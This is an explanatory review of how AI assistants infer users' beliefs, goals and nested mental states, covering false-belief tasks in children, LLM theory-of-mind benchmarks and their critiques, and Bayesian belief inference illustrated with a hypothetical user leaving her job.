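# How AI assistants model a user's changing beliefs, goals and nested mental states in conversation

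## What an assistant has to infer about the person it is helping

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for matters that go on for weeks, such as a job search, an illness in the family or a thesis. To help, an assistant has to know the subject and also work out what the person believes, wants and intends. People write down only some of this, and they change their minds as they go. Two older lines of research bear on the problem. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how people and apes work out what others think, and since at least the 1980s computer scientists have built dialogue programs that store assumptions about their users. Research on language models, the systems behind today's assistants, has brought the two together. Researchers now give these models the psychologists' tests and disagree about what the scores mean.

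Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and use these to predict what they will do. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because people can use them to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a man trying to get bananas he could not reach, then had her choose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials.

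Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah credited the man with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it, but they accepted that this experiment could not rule out a simpler explanation, which they called empathy. Sarah might have understood the man's goal and then picked what she would do in his place. Empathy in this sense means attributing a goal to another person without attributing separate knowledge to them. An assistant can fail in the same way if it recognizes a user's goal but answers as though the user knew everything in the assistant's own input.

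### Belief, desire, intention and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a belief as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case. People can hold a belief without reflecting on it. At any moment nearly all of a person's beliefs are out of mind, and some have never come to mind. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. Most readers had never considered this, but they would have agreed at once because it follows easily from other things they believe. Such beliefs, which philosophers call tacit, matter in conversation because people rarely state what they have never considered.

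*Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes beliefs, which are true if the world is the way the person believes it to be, from desires, which are satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants. So a user who has a fact wrong needs a correction, but a user who wants something unusual generally does not.

An intention is more than a strong desire. A person can want to leave a job for years without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) emphasizes commitment, since someone who intends to do something has, in a sense, finished deliberating about it. The same entry separates an intention for the future (to resign in June) from the intention with which someone acts now (writing a letter to keep a manager's goodwill). An assistant often sees the act and has to guess the intention behind it.

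Knowledge is easier to attribute than belief because it has to be true. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) shows why this matters by writing such attributions as short computer programs. For example, an observer has seen that a box labeled as candy contains a pencil, and wants to predict what a friend who has seen only the label will guess is inside. If the friend knew the contents, the program could point to the observer's own record of the box. To represent the friend's false belief, it needs a second record, in which the box holds candy, and it has to keep the two separate. A version of the programming language that can express "knows" but not "thinks" can't represent the second record. At best, it can attribute the observer's own information to the friend, which leads to the wrong prediction that the friend will guess "pencil".

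Belief and desire explain action together. In the Open Encyclopedia's example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. Someone who sees only the walk has to infer both the belief and the desire, and more than one pair will usually fit, such as wanting milk and thinking it is in the fridge.

The user state is what a user believes, wants, intends, knows and feels at a given moment of the conversation. A profile holds facts about the user that change slowly, such as expertise, background and lasting preferences. A user model is any representation of the user state that an assistant holds, and it can be wrong or out of date. *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (Wahlster, 1988) defines the term more narrowly, as a store of explicit assumptions about the user that may matter for how the system conducts the dialogue. A language model need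 not have a separate store. Its user model may be a line in saved notes, a remark in an earlier reply, or a pattern of activity inside the network.

Wahlster distinguished a user model, which contains assumptions about what the user thinks or wants, from other information about the user. Suppose a company database lists a bonus of 40 for Mr Jones, and a program answers "40" when Jones asks what his bonus is. The program has used information about Jones without needing a user model. A transcript is not a user model either. In one of Wahlster's invented dialogues, a user tells a tutoring program that San Francisco is the capital of California, and the program corrects the mistake. The remark stays in the record of the dialogue, but the belief has to come out of the user model once the user accepts the correction. So even with a perfect transcript, an assistant has to work out which statements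 the user still believes.

### The false-belief task

False beliefs are convenient for experimenters because a person who holds one will act differently from a person who knows the facts. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test on this in 1983. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks a child who has heard the story where Maxi will look for his chocolate when he comes back. The child knows it is in the drawer, but the right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi did not see the move.

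The abstract of the 1983 paper, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, gives results by age for children who each heard two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered both correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. When the four- to six-year-olds answered incorrectly, they had forgotten the original hiding place in only about a fifth of cases, so poor memory does not explain much of their errors.

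In the next part of the stories, the boy wanted either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had answered the first question correctly were also right 85% of the time about what he would do. They predicted that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one. Because the object was really in the new place, his attempt to deceive the rival would have revealed its true location. Predicting this requires combining the boy's intention with his false belief.

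This test covers only part of theory of mind. According to the entry on theory of mind in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, preschoolers in North America and Europe usually grasp first that people can want different things, then that people can believe different things, then that someone can be ignorant, then that someone can be wrong, and last that someone can hide a feeling. Children in China, Japan and Singapore grasp ignorance before differing beliefs, which the entry links to how parents talk to them.

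In 1985 Perner and Wimmer added a layer. Their new test concerned a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) retells the story:

1. Mary and John see the ice cream man in the park, and he tells them that he will be there all afternoon.
2. Mary goes home. The ice cream man then leaves too, and tells John that he is heading to the church.
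3. On the way he runs into Mary and tells her that he will be selling near the church.

Mary learns from the ice cream man that his van is at the church, but John does not know that they met. The experimenter asks the child where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream, and the right answer is the park. The experimenter also checks that the child understands that Mary knows where the van is, because a child who missed the meeting could say "the park" and be right by luck. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) reports that six- and seven-year-olds could answer the second-order question, which asks what one person thinks another believes. A version in *Pretense and Executive Function* ends with the boy going to find the girl and hearing from her mother that she has gone for ice cream, so where he looks for her depends on where he thinks she believes the van is.

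A wrong answer to the ice cream question is hard to interpret because the van is at the church and Mary also thinks it is there. A child who says "the church" may have ignored beliefs entirely or considered only Mary's. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used a story in which these two errors produce different answers. Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, and Murat sees her through the window, but she doesn't notice him. Later, while both children are away, their mother moves it to the TV stand. The child is asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is "the drawer". "The toy box" is where Murat believes the chocolate is, and "the TV stand" is where it actually is.

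Among 72 children aged five and six, 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were the toy box and 29% were the TV stand, so most of the children who failed were reasoning about a mind, but with one layer too few. Not all studies found this pattern. Arslan and colleagues cite preliminary results from another group in which 60% of answers at the same age simply followed reality.

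### Maya's three weeks

These stories give the relevant facts plainly, followed by a direct question, but an assistant gets neither. For example, a user called Maya might spend three weeks asking for help leaving her job.

- In week one she says that she must give three months' notice. She has also pasted in her contract, which is the one in force, and the notice period in it is one month.
- In week two she mentions that her father is ill and that she will move north.
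- In week three she wants a resignation letter for Tom, her manager, and writes: "Word it so Tom doesn't think I decided before the bonus." She does not paste the contract again, because she assumes that the assistant remembers it.

Maya's belief about the notice period is false, like Maxi's belief about where his chocolate is. The assistant has the contract, while Maya is relying on something else, perhaps an old job or a colleague's remark. Like Jones's bonus in the database, the contract gives the assistant the right number but doesn't show what number Maya has in mind. Her use of "must" suggests she believes she has an obligation. Had she written "I'll give three months' notice", she might have known the rule and been offering extra time as a courtesy, in which case there would be nothing to correct.

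The news in week two changes her goal, although she never says so. Jobs near her current home are no longer useful to her, and an assistant that keeps suggesting them has recorded what she said without inferring what it means for her search. She almost certainly wants work in the north now. She is probably moving because of her father, though she only mentioned the two facts together. The assistant would be guessing if it assumed she also wants shorter hours to look after him, since she might equally need more money. It could act on the location without asking, but it should probably ask about the hours.

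With the letter, a third person comes in. Maya has a wish about what Tom will believe, and the belief in question concerns her own earlier state of mind. Her word "decided" carries the difference between desire and intention: Tom may well have noticed that she was unhappy, and what she wants to keep from him is the idea that her mind was made up before the money came. To meet the request, an assistant has to read its own draft as Tom would. "After several weeks of careful thought" is a polite and accurate phrase for a resignation letter, and it would give her away. (If she had in fact decided by week one, she may be asking for help in misleading Tom, and the assistant has to weigh that too.)

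Finally, Maya believes that the assistant still has the contract. This is a good candidate for a tacit belief, because she has probably never asked herself whether it does, and the only sign of the belief is something she did not do.

Whether she is right depends on how a language model receives a conversation. The model processes its whole input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). For an assistant, the input is mainly the text of the current conversation, up to a maximum length called the context window. Many assistants also have a stored memory of notes from earlier conversations, and the software copies some of these notes into the input of a new conversation.

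If Maya has kept to one long conversation that still fits in the window, the model can still read the whole contract. If she started a new conversation each week, the model has only the saved notes, which might include the clause itself, or "user is leaving her job", or, worse, "user has a three-month notice period". That last note would carry her mistake into the letter and could also affect when she resigns. If she wants to be in the north by the first of September, she has to resign by the first of June with three months' notice, but can wait until the first of August with one month's notice. If the bonus arrives in May, waiting those two extra months would do more than any choice of words to stop Tom from drawing the conclusion she fears.

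## How theory-of-mind tests differ from a real conversation

Researchers usually measure theory of mind in language models with controlled tests. A controlled test is a short story or scripted dialogue followed by questions whose right answers the authors have fixed in advance, as in the story of Maxi and the chocolate. Maya's mistake about her notice period would fit the same format:

> Maya's contract requires one month's notice. She has not read that clause, and a colleague told her the company requires three months. How much notice does Maya think she has to give? (a) One month. (b) Three months.

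A current assistant would almost certainly choose (b). But it might still write Maya a letter with the wrong leaving date, because in a conversation it has to work out for itself most of what this question supplies.

One difference is that the test's author has already listed the possible beliefs. In the conversation, Maya's "must" has several possible explanations, including that she thinks a later agreement replaced the contract. The assistant has to think of these explanations itself, and it might miss the true one.

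The test question also identifies the belief that matters. Maya has beliefs about Tom, the bonus, her father's illness and the job market in the north, and in week three she asks for a letter. The assistant has to notice without being told that a belief about notice periods is relevant to that letter.

In the test, the model reads about Maya from outside, and the text includes her colleague's remark, which she would probably never think to mention. As her assistant, the model takes part in the conversation. She has beliefs about it, such as that it still has the contract, and its replies affect what she believes next. If it drafts a letter with a leaving date three months away, she will reasonably take that as confirmation.

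Classic theory-of-mind tests have one question about one point in a story, although some newer tests follow beliefs as they change. In a real conversation, a user's goals can change over time, as when Maya stops wanting a job near home in week two without saying so.

The right answer is known because the test's author invented Maya. If she were a real user, there would be no answer key. A researcher could ask her when she decided to leave, but she might not be sure, and by then the assistant's drafts might have influenced her memory of it.

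Finally, a model that picks (a) on the test only loses one mark, but an error with the real Maya can affect her, and some errors do much more harm than others. She reads one unnecessary sentence about her contract if the assistant wrongly assumes that she is mistaken, but she may resign two months too early if it wrongly assumes that she knows the rule.

Some of these differences make the conversation easier. An assistant can ask "Is the three months in your contract?", and users correct mistakes they notice. So a model that is mediocre at guessing could still serve Maya well if it knew when to ask, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

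### From test scores to assistance

Given these differences, anyone who treats a high score as good news for users is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. A model that passes the tests does so by working out what the characters believe.
2. It can still do this when the wording, the setting or the form of the question changes.
3. Helping a user calls for the same ability.
4. A model that has the ability will use it in its replies, and users will be better off.

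If all four hold, models with higher scores should be better assistants, at least where good help depends on understanding the user. Most of the published debate has been about whether models really infer beliefs.

### Do models pass by working out beliefs?

In a study first posted in February 2023 and published in its final version in 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 11 models two kinds of false-belief story. One was the moved-object kind, like Maxi's. In the other, a character called Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Keller and Eisenmann recount that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks to prevent models from answering from memory. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports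 the controversial conclusion that either theory of mind had emerged in language models by itself or the classic tasks do not measure it.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied within the month. He changed one detail of the popcorn story at a time so that the label should no longer fool Sam. GPT-3.5 had passed the original, but it still gave a high probability to the statement that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate:

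- 95% when the bag was made of clear plastic
- 98% when Sam could not read
- 97% when a friend she trusts had told her that the bag held popcorn
- 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself

This answer suggests that GPT-3.5 had learned how such stories usually end and did not work out what Sam had seen, read and done.

A more charitable reading of the clear-bag errors is that they came partly from missing common sense rather than from poor reasoning about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story in small steps to find out where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it, and many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated this explicitly. The distinction is scientifically important, though a user would get the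 same wrong answer either way.

People also make mistakes on these stories. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wide set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did poorly at spotting a faux pas. Hu and colleagues point out that people in the same study also did worse on Ullman-style alterations, although the models' scores fell further.

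The faux pas results show how a test score can overstate or understate a model's ability. LLaMA2, a weaker model, outperformed people, but follow-up tests suggested that it did so only because it tended to attribute ignorance. That tendency gives the right answer because the speaker in a faux pas doesn't know that the remark will hurt. GPT-4 scored low because it avoided committing to a conclusion, though the follow-up tests indicated that it could make the inference.

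Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, think the two camps were often answering different questions. Kosinski showed that a model can give the answers people give, while Ullman's alterations provided evidence about whether it reaches them the way people do. They compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal touches a red dot on its forehead, showing that it recognizes itself. An engineer could build a robot that passes the test without recognizing itself, simply by making it raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors pick up a red dot.

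A model can pass a theory-of-mind test without reasoning about beliefs. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually kept there. Companies may also update a model on published failures, so that it passes those items without reasoning any better. A model can also fail an item for a reason other than poor reasoning about beliefs. One altered popcorn story adds that Sam cannot taste what is in the bag, and a careful reader may assume this detail has a purpose and conclude that Sam has only the label to go on. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned association, one by one, as researchers do with animals.

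Newer models have weakened Ullman's objection. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested reasoning models, which companies train to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers wrote seven new alterations based on Ullman's principles, with two questions each, because the originals might have been in the training data. Claude earned 10 of the 14 possible points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes there are shoes inside, and it corrected itself only when the researchers asked why.

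de Haan and colleagues credit the improvement to models finding the right line of thought more reliably, and they doubt that reasoning training added a new kind of ability. With 14 questions the study can't settle that, but it fits how the remaining errors look. No model fully solved two of the alterations, both to the moved-object story. In one, the containers are transparent. In the other, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. Adu would see the flower as soon as he walked in, but Claude predicted that he would go to the chest, having noted in its reasoning that "this is a classic false belief task".

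The researchers suspect that these two require picturing the scene. That may be right, but the same models mostly answered correctly when the label story used a transparent container, so the familiarity of a famous plot seems at least as likely an explanation. A conversation with Maya has no famous plot to mislead the model, but it also lacks the cue that there is a false belief to find.

High scores on false-belief questions can also mislead, because a model that expects people to be wrong will do very well on them. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a reworded moved-object test that also included characters whose beliefs were true. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% correct on false-belief questions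 and 80.5% on true-belief ones. An assistant that expected Maya to be wrong would keep giving her corrections she did not need, since most of what she believes about her own job is true.

Current models get most stories like Ullman's right, so his original examples are no longer good evidence about them. It is still unclear whether the models do this by working out beliefs, and the true-belief results suggest that some of the earlier reasoning models relied partly on something else.

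### Does the ability survive a change of setting?

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) moved the test from stories to conversations. Stories often give away what a character knows with lines such as "Carlos did not see this", which people rarely say aloud. In FANToM's 256 conversations, written by a language model, several people make small talk and some of them leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee while the others discuss Linda's new dog, a golden retriever, so when she returns she doesn't know what they said about it.

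The researchers then asked about the same fact in six ways. A model had to say in its own words what breed Kailey would think the dog is, and choose between two answers to that question. It had to list everyone who could name the breed and everyone who had the information that it was a golden retriever, and then answer yes or no for each person on both points. All six depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. A model that had kept track of this should get them all right, so under the strictest scoring a set counts only if every answer is correct. Kim and colleagues call it illusory theory of mind when a model answers some of these questions correctly and fails others that need the same reasoning.

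With the free-form question left out of this score, GPT-4 got 26.6% of the sets entirely right in June 2023 when told to think step by step, compared with 87.5% for graduate students. In October, nominally the same version of GPT-4 scored 14.8%, which illustrates how hard it is to study a commercial model whose behaviour can change between measurements.

A 2026 re-run used a sample of 174 question sets and a language model as the grader. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the strict measure, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. GPT-4's 26.6% is a fairer baseline than the 12.3% that the re-run gives as the best 2023 score, but the improvement is large against either. Newer models have come out since, so the remaining gap may be smaller now.

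The gap between the students and the 2023 models is also less certain than it looks. The students answered only 32 sets and got 28 right (87.5%), which is consistent with a true rate between about 72% and 95%. The students also skipped the yes/no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for people, while the models had to get those right as well.

In the re-run, models did much better at choosing between two stated beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something, which is some evidence that supplying the options makes the task easier. Opus 4.8 credited Nathaniel with knowing a story about volunteering in Ecuador that another speaker had told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 tended to make the opposite error. It left out a participant who had heard the relevant remark, apparently because he never said that his view had changed.

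At least one answer in the key is also doubtful. Elena hears Collin describe a family tradition and then leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin thinks Nina has not heard about the tradition. A model answered that he thinks she has, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and this was marked wrong. Deciding the answers in advance is harder once the test material starts to resemble real conversation.

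In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ran three studies on GPT-4o, and for most of this work they did not score the model against human answers. They reasoned that if a model has a theory of how minds produce behaviour, its answers should be consistent with one another, whether or not they match ours.

The first was about coherence, meaning whether the model systematically combines beliefs, desires and effort to predict what someone will do. In the test scenario, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied what was in the containers, what Jason believed was in them and which fruit he liked, in all 243 combinations, and asked which container he would open. GPT-4o's predictions best matched a rule-based model that used beliefs, desires and the effort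 of walking. The nearby box was the right prediction 85% of the time, so always guessing "box" would have scored well, but GPT-4o's answers fit the rule-based model better than that shortcut.

The second study tested whether the theory was abstract enough to work in a new setting. It replaced the fruit with film genres and the containers with two screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and one in 90. Every case in the first setting had an exact counterpart in the second, so the predictions should have matched, but their correlation was only 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match). When GPT-4o inferred the character's beliefs and desires from its actions, the inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well (0.78), but those about desires hardly did (0.18). A perfect match may be too much to expect, since people might also treat an 85-minute wait differently from a fifty-step walk, but that doesn't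 explain a correlation as low as 0.18.

In the third study, the researchers tested whether a model's inferences from actions to mental states were consistent with its predictions from mental states to actions. If a model infers from Maya's request for careful wording that she fears Tom's suspicion, it should also predict that someone with that fear would ask for careful wording. GPT-4o often failed the equivalent test with fruit and films, even when the researchers would have accepted any mental state from which it predicted the observed action.

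However, the researchers tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and they ran it in November 2024. They expected other models to perform similarly, but their data don't show that today's models would. Their method will probably stay useful longer than the result, because researchers can keep inventing new pairs of settings indefinitely, and no company can train on them beforehand.

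### Would a better test-taker be a better assistant?

Even a model that reliably worked out beliefs in every setting might not have what a user needs. In *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue from the user's perspective that the tests capture only one dimension of theory of mind, have weak validity, and mostly have the model read about a static situation involving other people. In Maya's case, the hard parts are noticing that her notice period matters and deciding whether to raise it, and the written question tests neither. Most tests also measure only whether a model can predict what others will do, not whether it acts well on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues (2025) call this predictive ability literal theory of mind in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*.

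Wang and colleagues want to keep the tests, and there is a good case for doing so. Suppose an assistant gives Maya a letter with the phrase "after several weeks of careful thought". The letter alone doesn't show whether the assistant failed to work out what Tom would conclude, lost track of her instruction in a long conversation, or fell back on a stock phrase. A controlled test can isolate the inference about Tom, and because it has a known right answer, anyone can check the result and compare models on it.

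Hu and colleagues defend "pure" tests of theory of mind, arguing that the more characters, length and unfamiliar detail researchers add, the more a test measures memory and general reasoning. They make an exception for products that could harm users emotionally or physically, where a developer may want the model to cope however complicated the situation is.

This is a strong argument for using the tests to find out why a model fails, but it doesn't show that a model that passes will help users well. An assistant will probably miss Maya's mistake in conversation if it can't answer the written question about her, and it may miss the mistake even if it answers that question easily.

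Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested directly whether models that score higher on theory-of-mind tests also help users more. They applied four methods that raise these scores to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, though one of the training methods was not available for GPT-4o. Two of the methods instruct the model, for example to consider first what a person knows, and two train it further. After checking that scores on existing tests went up, they measured how well the models helped.

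No method produced a statistically significant gain in maths, physics, coding or document editing when tested with simulated users (language models instructed to play the user). GPT-4o's overall accuracy on a set of exam-style problems rose from 83.2% to at most 83.4%, and one method lowered Llama's physics score by 6.6 points. Results were better in counselling, where GPT-4o's average rating on one set of mental-health conversations rose from 7.37 to 7.58, with clear gains in listening and empathy. But both training methods lowered Llama's ratings for ethics.

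The researchers also asked 100 people to talk to the models about a problem they chose, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and to rank anonymous replies over three rounds. The improved versions ranked slightly higher on average, but the differences were not significant. Agreement between people's rankings was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

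This is the most direct evidence against expecting test gains to carry over, but it has two weaknesses. Both models are old. The tasks also may not have required much theory of mind, because an exam problem already contains nearly everything a model needs to solve it, and a user who asks for help with one rarely has a false belief that changes the right answer. Gong and colleagues suggest that the gains in counselling were real but too small for users to notice, which is plausible given that ratings moved by a fifth of a point. A harder test of whether gains carry over would use requests like Maya's, in which the user is wrong about something she hasn't mentioned and the assistant has to notice this to help her well.

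## Inferring a belief the user has not stated

Before an assistant can correct Maya's mistake about her notice period, it has to infer the belief behind what she writes. Cognitive scientists have a well-developed account of how people do this. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled how an observer attributes a belief and a desire to someone at the same time. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added what the person perceives and used the person's movement through a small space as evidence. The account starts with a forward model of behaviour, in which people form beliefs from what they see and already know, then take the most efficient route to what they want. An observer can run this model in reverse to look for the beliefs and desires that would have made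 an observed action likely.

For a conversation, the reasoning fits in one line:

P(b | o, g, h) ∝ P(h | o, g, b) · P(b | o, g)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". The other symbols are:

- b, a belief the user might hold, such as that the notice period is three months
- o, what the user has seen (Maya has had the contract in her hands, though she may never have read the clause)
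- g, the request, here a resignation letter
- h, the conversation so far
- ∝, "is proportional to"

The prior, P(b | o, g), is the probability of the belief before the assistant considers the conversation. The likelihood, P(h | o, g, b), is the probability that the user would have written these things if she held that belief. Multiplying the two for each candidate belief, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products, gives the posterior, P(b | o, g, h), which is the probability of the belief given the conversation.

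*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of requests that rest on false beliefs, uses the same formula to describe the task conceptually. The formula describes what a good inference would achieve, and a language model could reach the same answer without doing the arithmetic.

### A worked example

Suppose Maya wants to leave on 1 June and writes, "I must resign by 1 March." She may believe that her notice period is three months. Or she may know that it is one month and want a margin. With invented but reasonable numbers, the calculation looks like this:

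| What Maya believes | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice is three months | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Notice is one month, and she wants a margin | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The first likelihood is high because someone who believes they must give three months' notice and wants to leave on 1 June has hardly any other date to give. The second is low because someone who knows the real rule could pick any date up to 1 May, and would be more likely to write "I'd like to" than "I must". The products add up to 0.62, and 0.54 divided by 0.62 is about 0.87.

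Her wording does most of the work here. With a prior of only 0.3 for the mistake, the posterior would still be 0.66. But if she had written "I'd like to resign by 1 March", the likelihoods might be 0.1 and 0.5, and the posterior for the mistake would drop to 0.23 even with the original prior. (The sentence belongs in h. If the assistant also let it raise the prior, it would be counting the same evidence twice.)

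The two readings call for different replies. If Maya is mistaken, she needs to hear that her contract requires only one month's notice, so she can wait until 1 May. If she wants a margin, she needs a letter dated 1 March and perhaps some help planning the handover. The assistant can mention the clause without being confident that she is mistaken. If leaving the mistake uncorrected is fifty times as bad as adding an unnecessary sentence, it should mention the clause whenever the probability of a mistake is above about 2%. Here the probability is 0.87, far above that threshold. A sentence that gives the clause and asks whether she wants the longer notice anyway would work for both readings.

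The 0.87 is the probability that Maya believes the notice period is three months, not the probability that she is right. Suppose the assistant also considers the possibility that a later agreement, which it hasn't seen, raised the period to three months and that Maya knows this. It moves 0.1 from the first prior to this new possibility, which has the same likelihood of 0.9. The probability that Maya believes the period is three months is still 0.87, but the probability that she is wrong falls to 0.73.

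If the assistant confuses the user's beliefs about the contract with its actual terms, it can treat her confidence as evidence of what the terms are, or treat the terms as proof of what she believes.

### Why the words don't settle it

According to *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds*, the Bayesian model has been successful at least in constrained settings with a limited set of possible beliefs and desires. The example above was constrained in the same way, because it came with two candidates. In an open conversation, many combinations of belief and goal could explain "I must resign by 1 March":

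- Maya thinks notice is three months and wants to leave on 1 June.
- She knows it is one month, but has promised Tom a long handover.
- She knows it is one month, and wants to resign before she loses her nerve.

Each would make a different reply useful. Her next message might rule one out, but it might also suggest others.

More evidence can't fully solve this problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for goals. It models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's reasoning and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, so every pair for which p(R) = π fits the evidence. Every possible R belongs to at least one such pair, because a planner could ignore R and always produce π. So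 even knowing exactly what someone would do in every situation would not, on its own, rule out any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another reverses both the goals and the planning, and is about as simple as the sensible explanation. Under that explanation, Maya dreads leaving and reliably does whatever will make her leave.

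Their proof is about goals and planning, and it includes false beliefs only as one of the limits on how well people plan. It still matters for Maya, because her mistake about the notice period affects how she acts on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of them too, which would explain why assistants don't suggest that Maya secretly dreads leaving. These assumptions rule out absurd explanations, but all three in the list above are sensible. Asking her would help, though the assistant would still have to assume that she will answer honestly.

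The assistant also has to think of the right explanation before it can assign that explanation a probability. *MindZero* (2026) notes that exact Bayesian inference can be intractable because the space of possible mental states is infinite and computing the likelihood for each state requires working out what a person in that state would do. It therefore trains a model to produce good candidate states and their probabilities directly.

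People also seem to use a shortcut. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word being spelled. The model that best predicted their guesses used familiar letter patterns to propose a few words, then checked how well each one explained the stacking. It was about as accurate as an exact calculation over hundreds of words and needed much less computation. It also reproduced people's errors when the first few letters suggested the wrong word. An assistant that generates candidates this way could make the same kind of error with Maya. If she uses a phrase that usually comes from people who want a long handover, the assistant might not consider that she has the rule wrong.

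The likelihood also involves an open list, because the 0.2 in the example depends on what else Maya could have written, such as "I'd like to" instead of "I must". *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests of these models usually skip finding alternative actions, although people have to do this before they can reason about anyone. The researchers used one language-model component to propose alternatives and another to estimate the desire, risk and effort involved in each. This seems a promising use of language models, which are good at suggesting what people might plausibly do or write.

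### Confusing what the user believes with what is true

A model can fail to acknowledge a user's belief even when the user states it. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on the 13,000 questions in KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes we use. The model explains that this is a myth and doesn't acknowledge that he believes it.

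Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models from GPT-4o (May 2024) onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user wrote "I believe that...". Older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that...", accuracy fell by only 1.6% for the newer models and 15.5% for the older ones.

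The third-person result shows that the newer models could represent a false belief well, but mostly failed when the user held the belief. A likely reason is that companies train assistants to correct users' factual errors, and Mary is not the user.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase the Belief* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) supports this explanation. The study tested ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on KaBLE's first-person questions, using 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The questions had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", so the right answer was always yes. In one case, the user supposed that the First Crusade was meant to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B objected that the rulers were Muslim and answered no.

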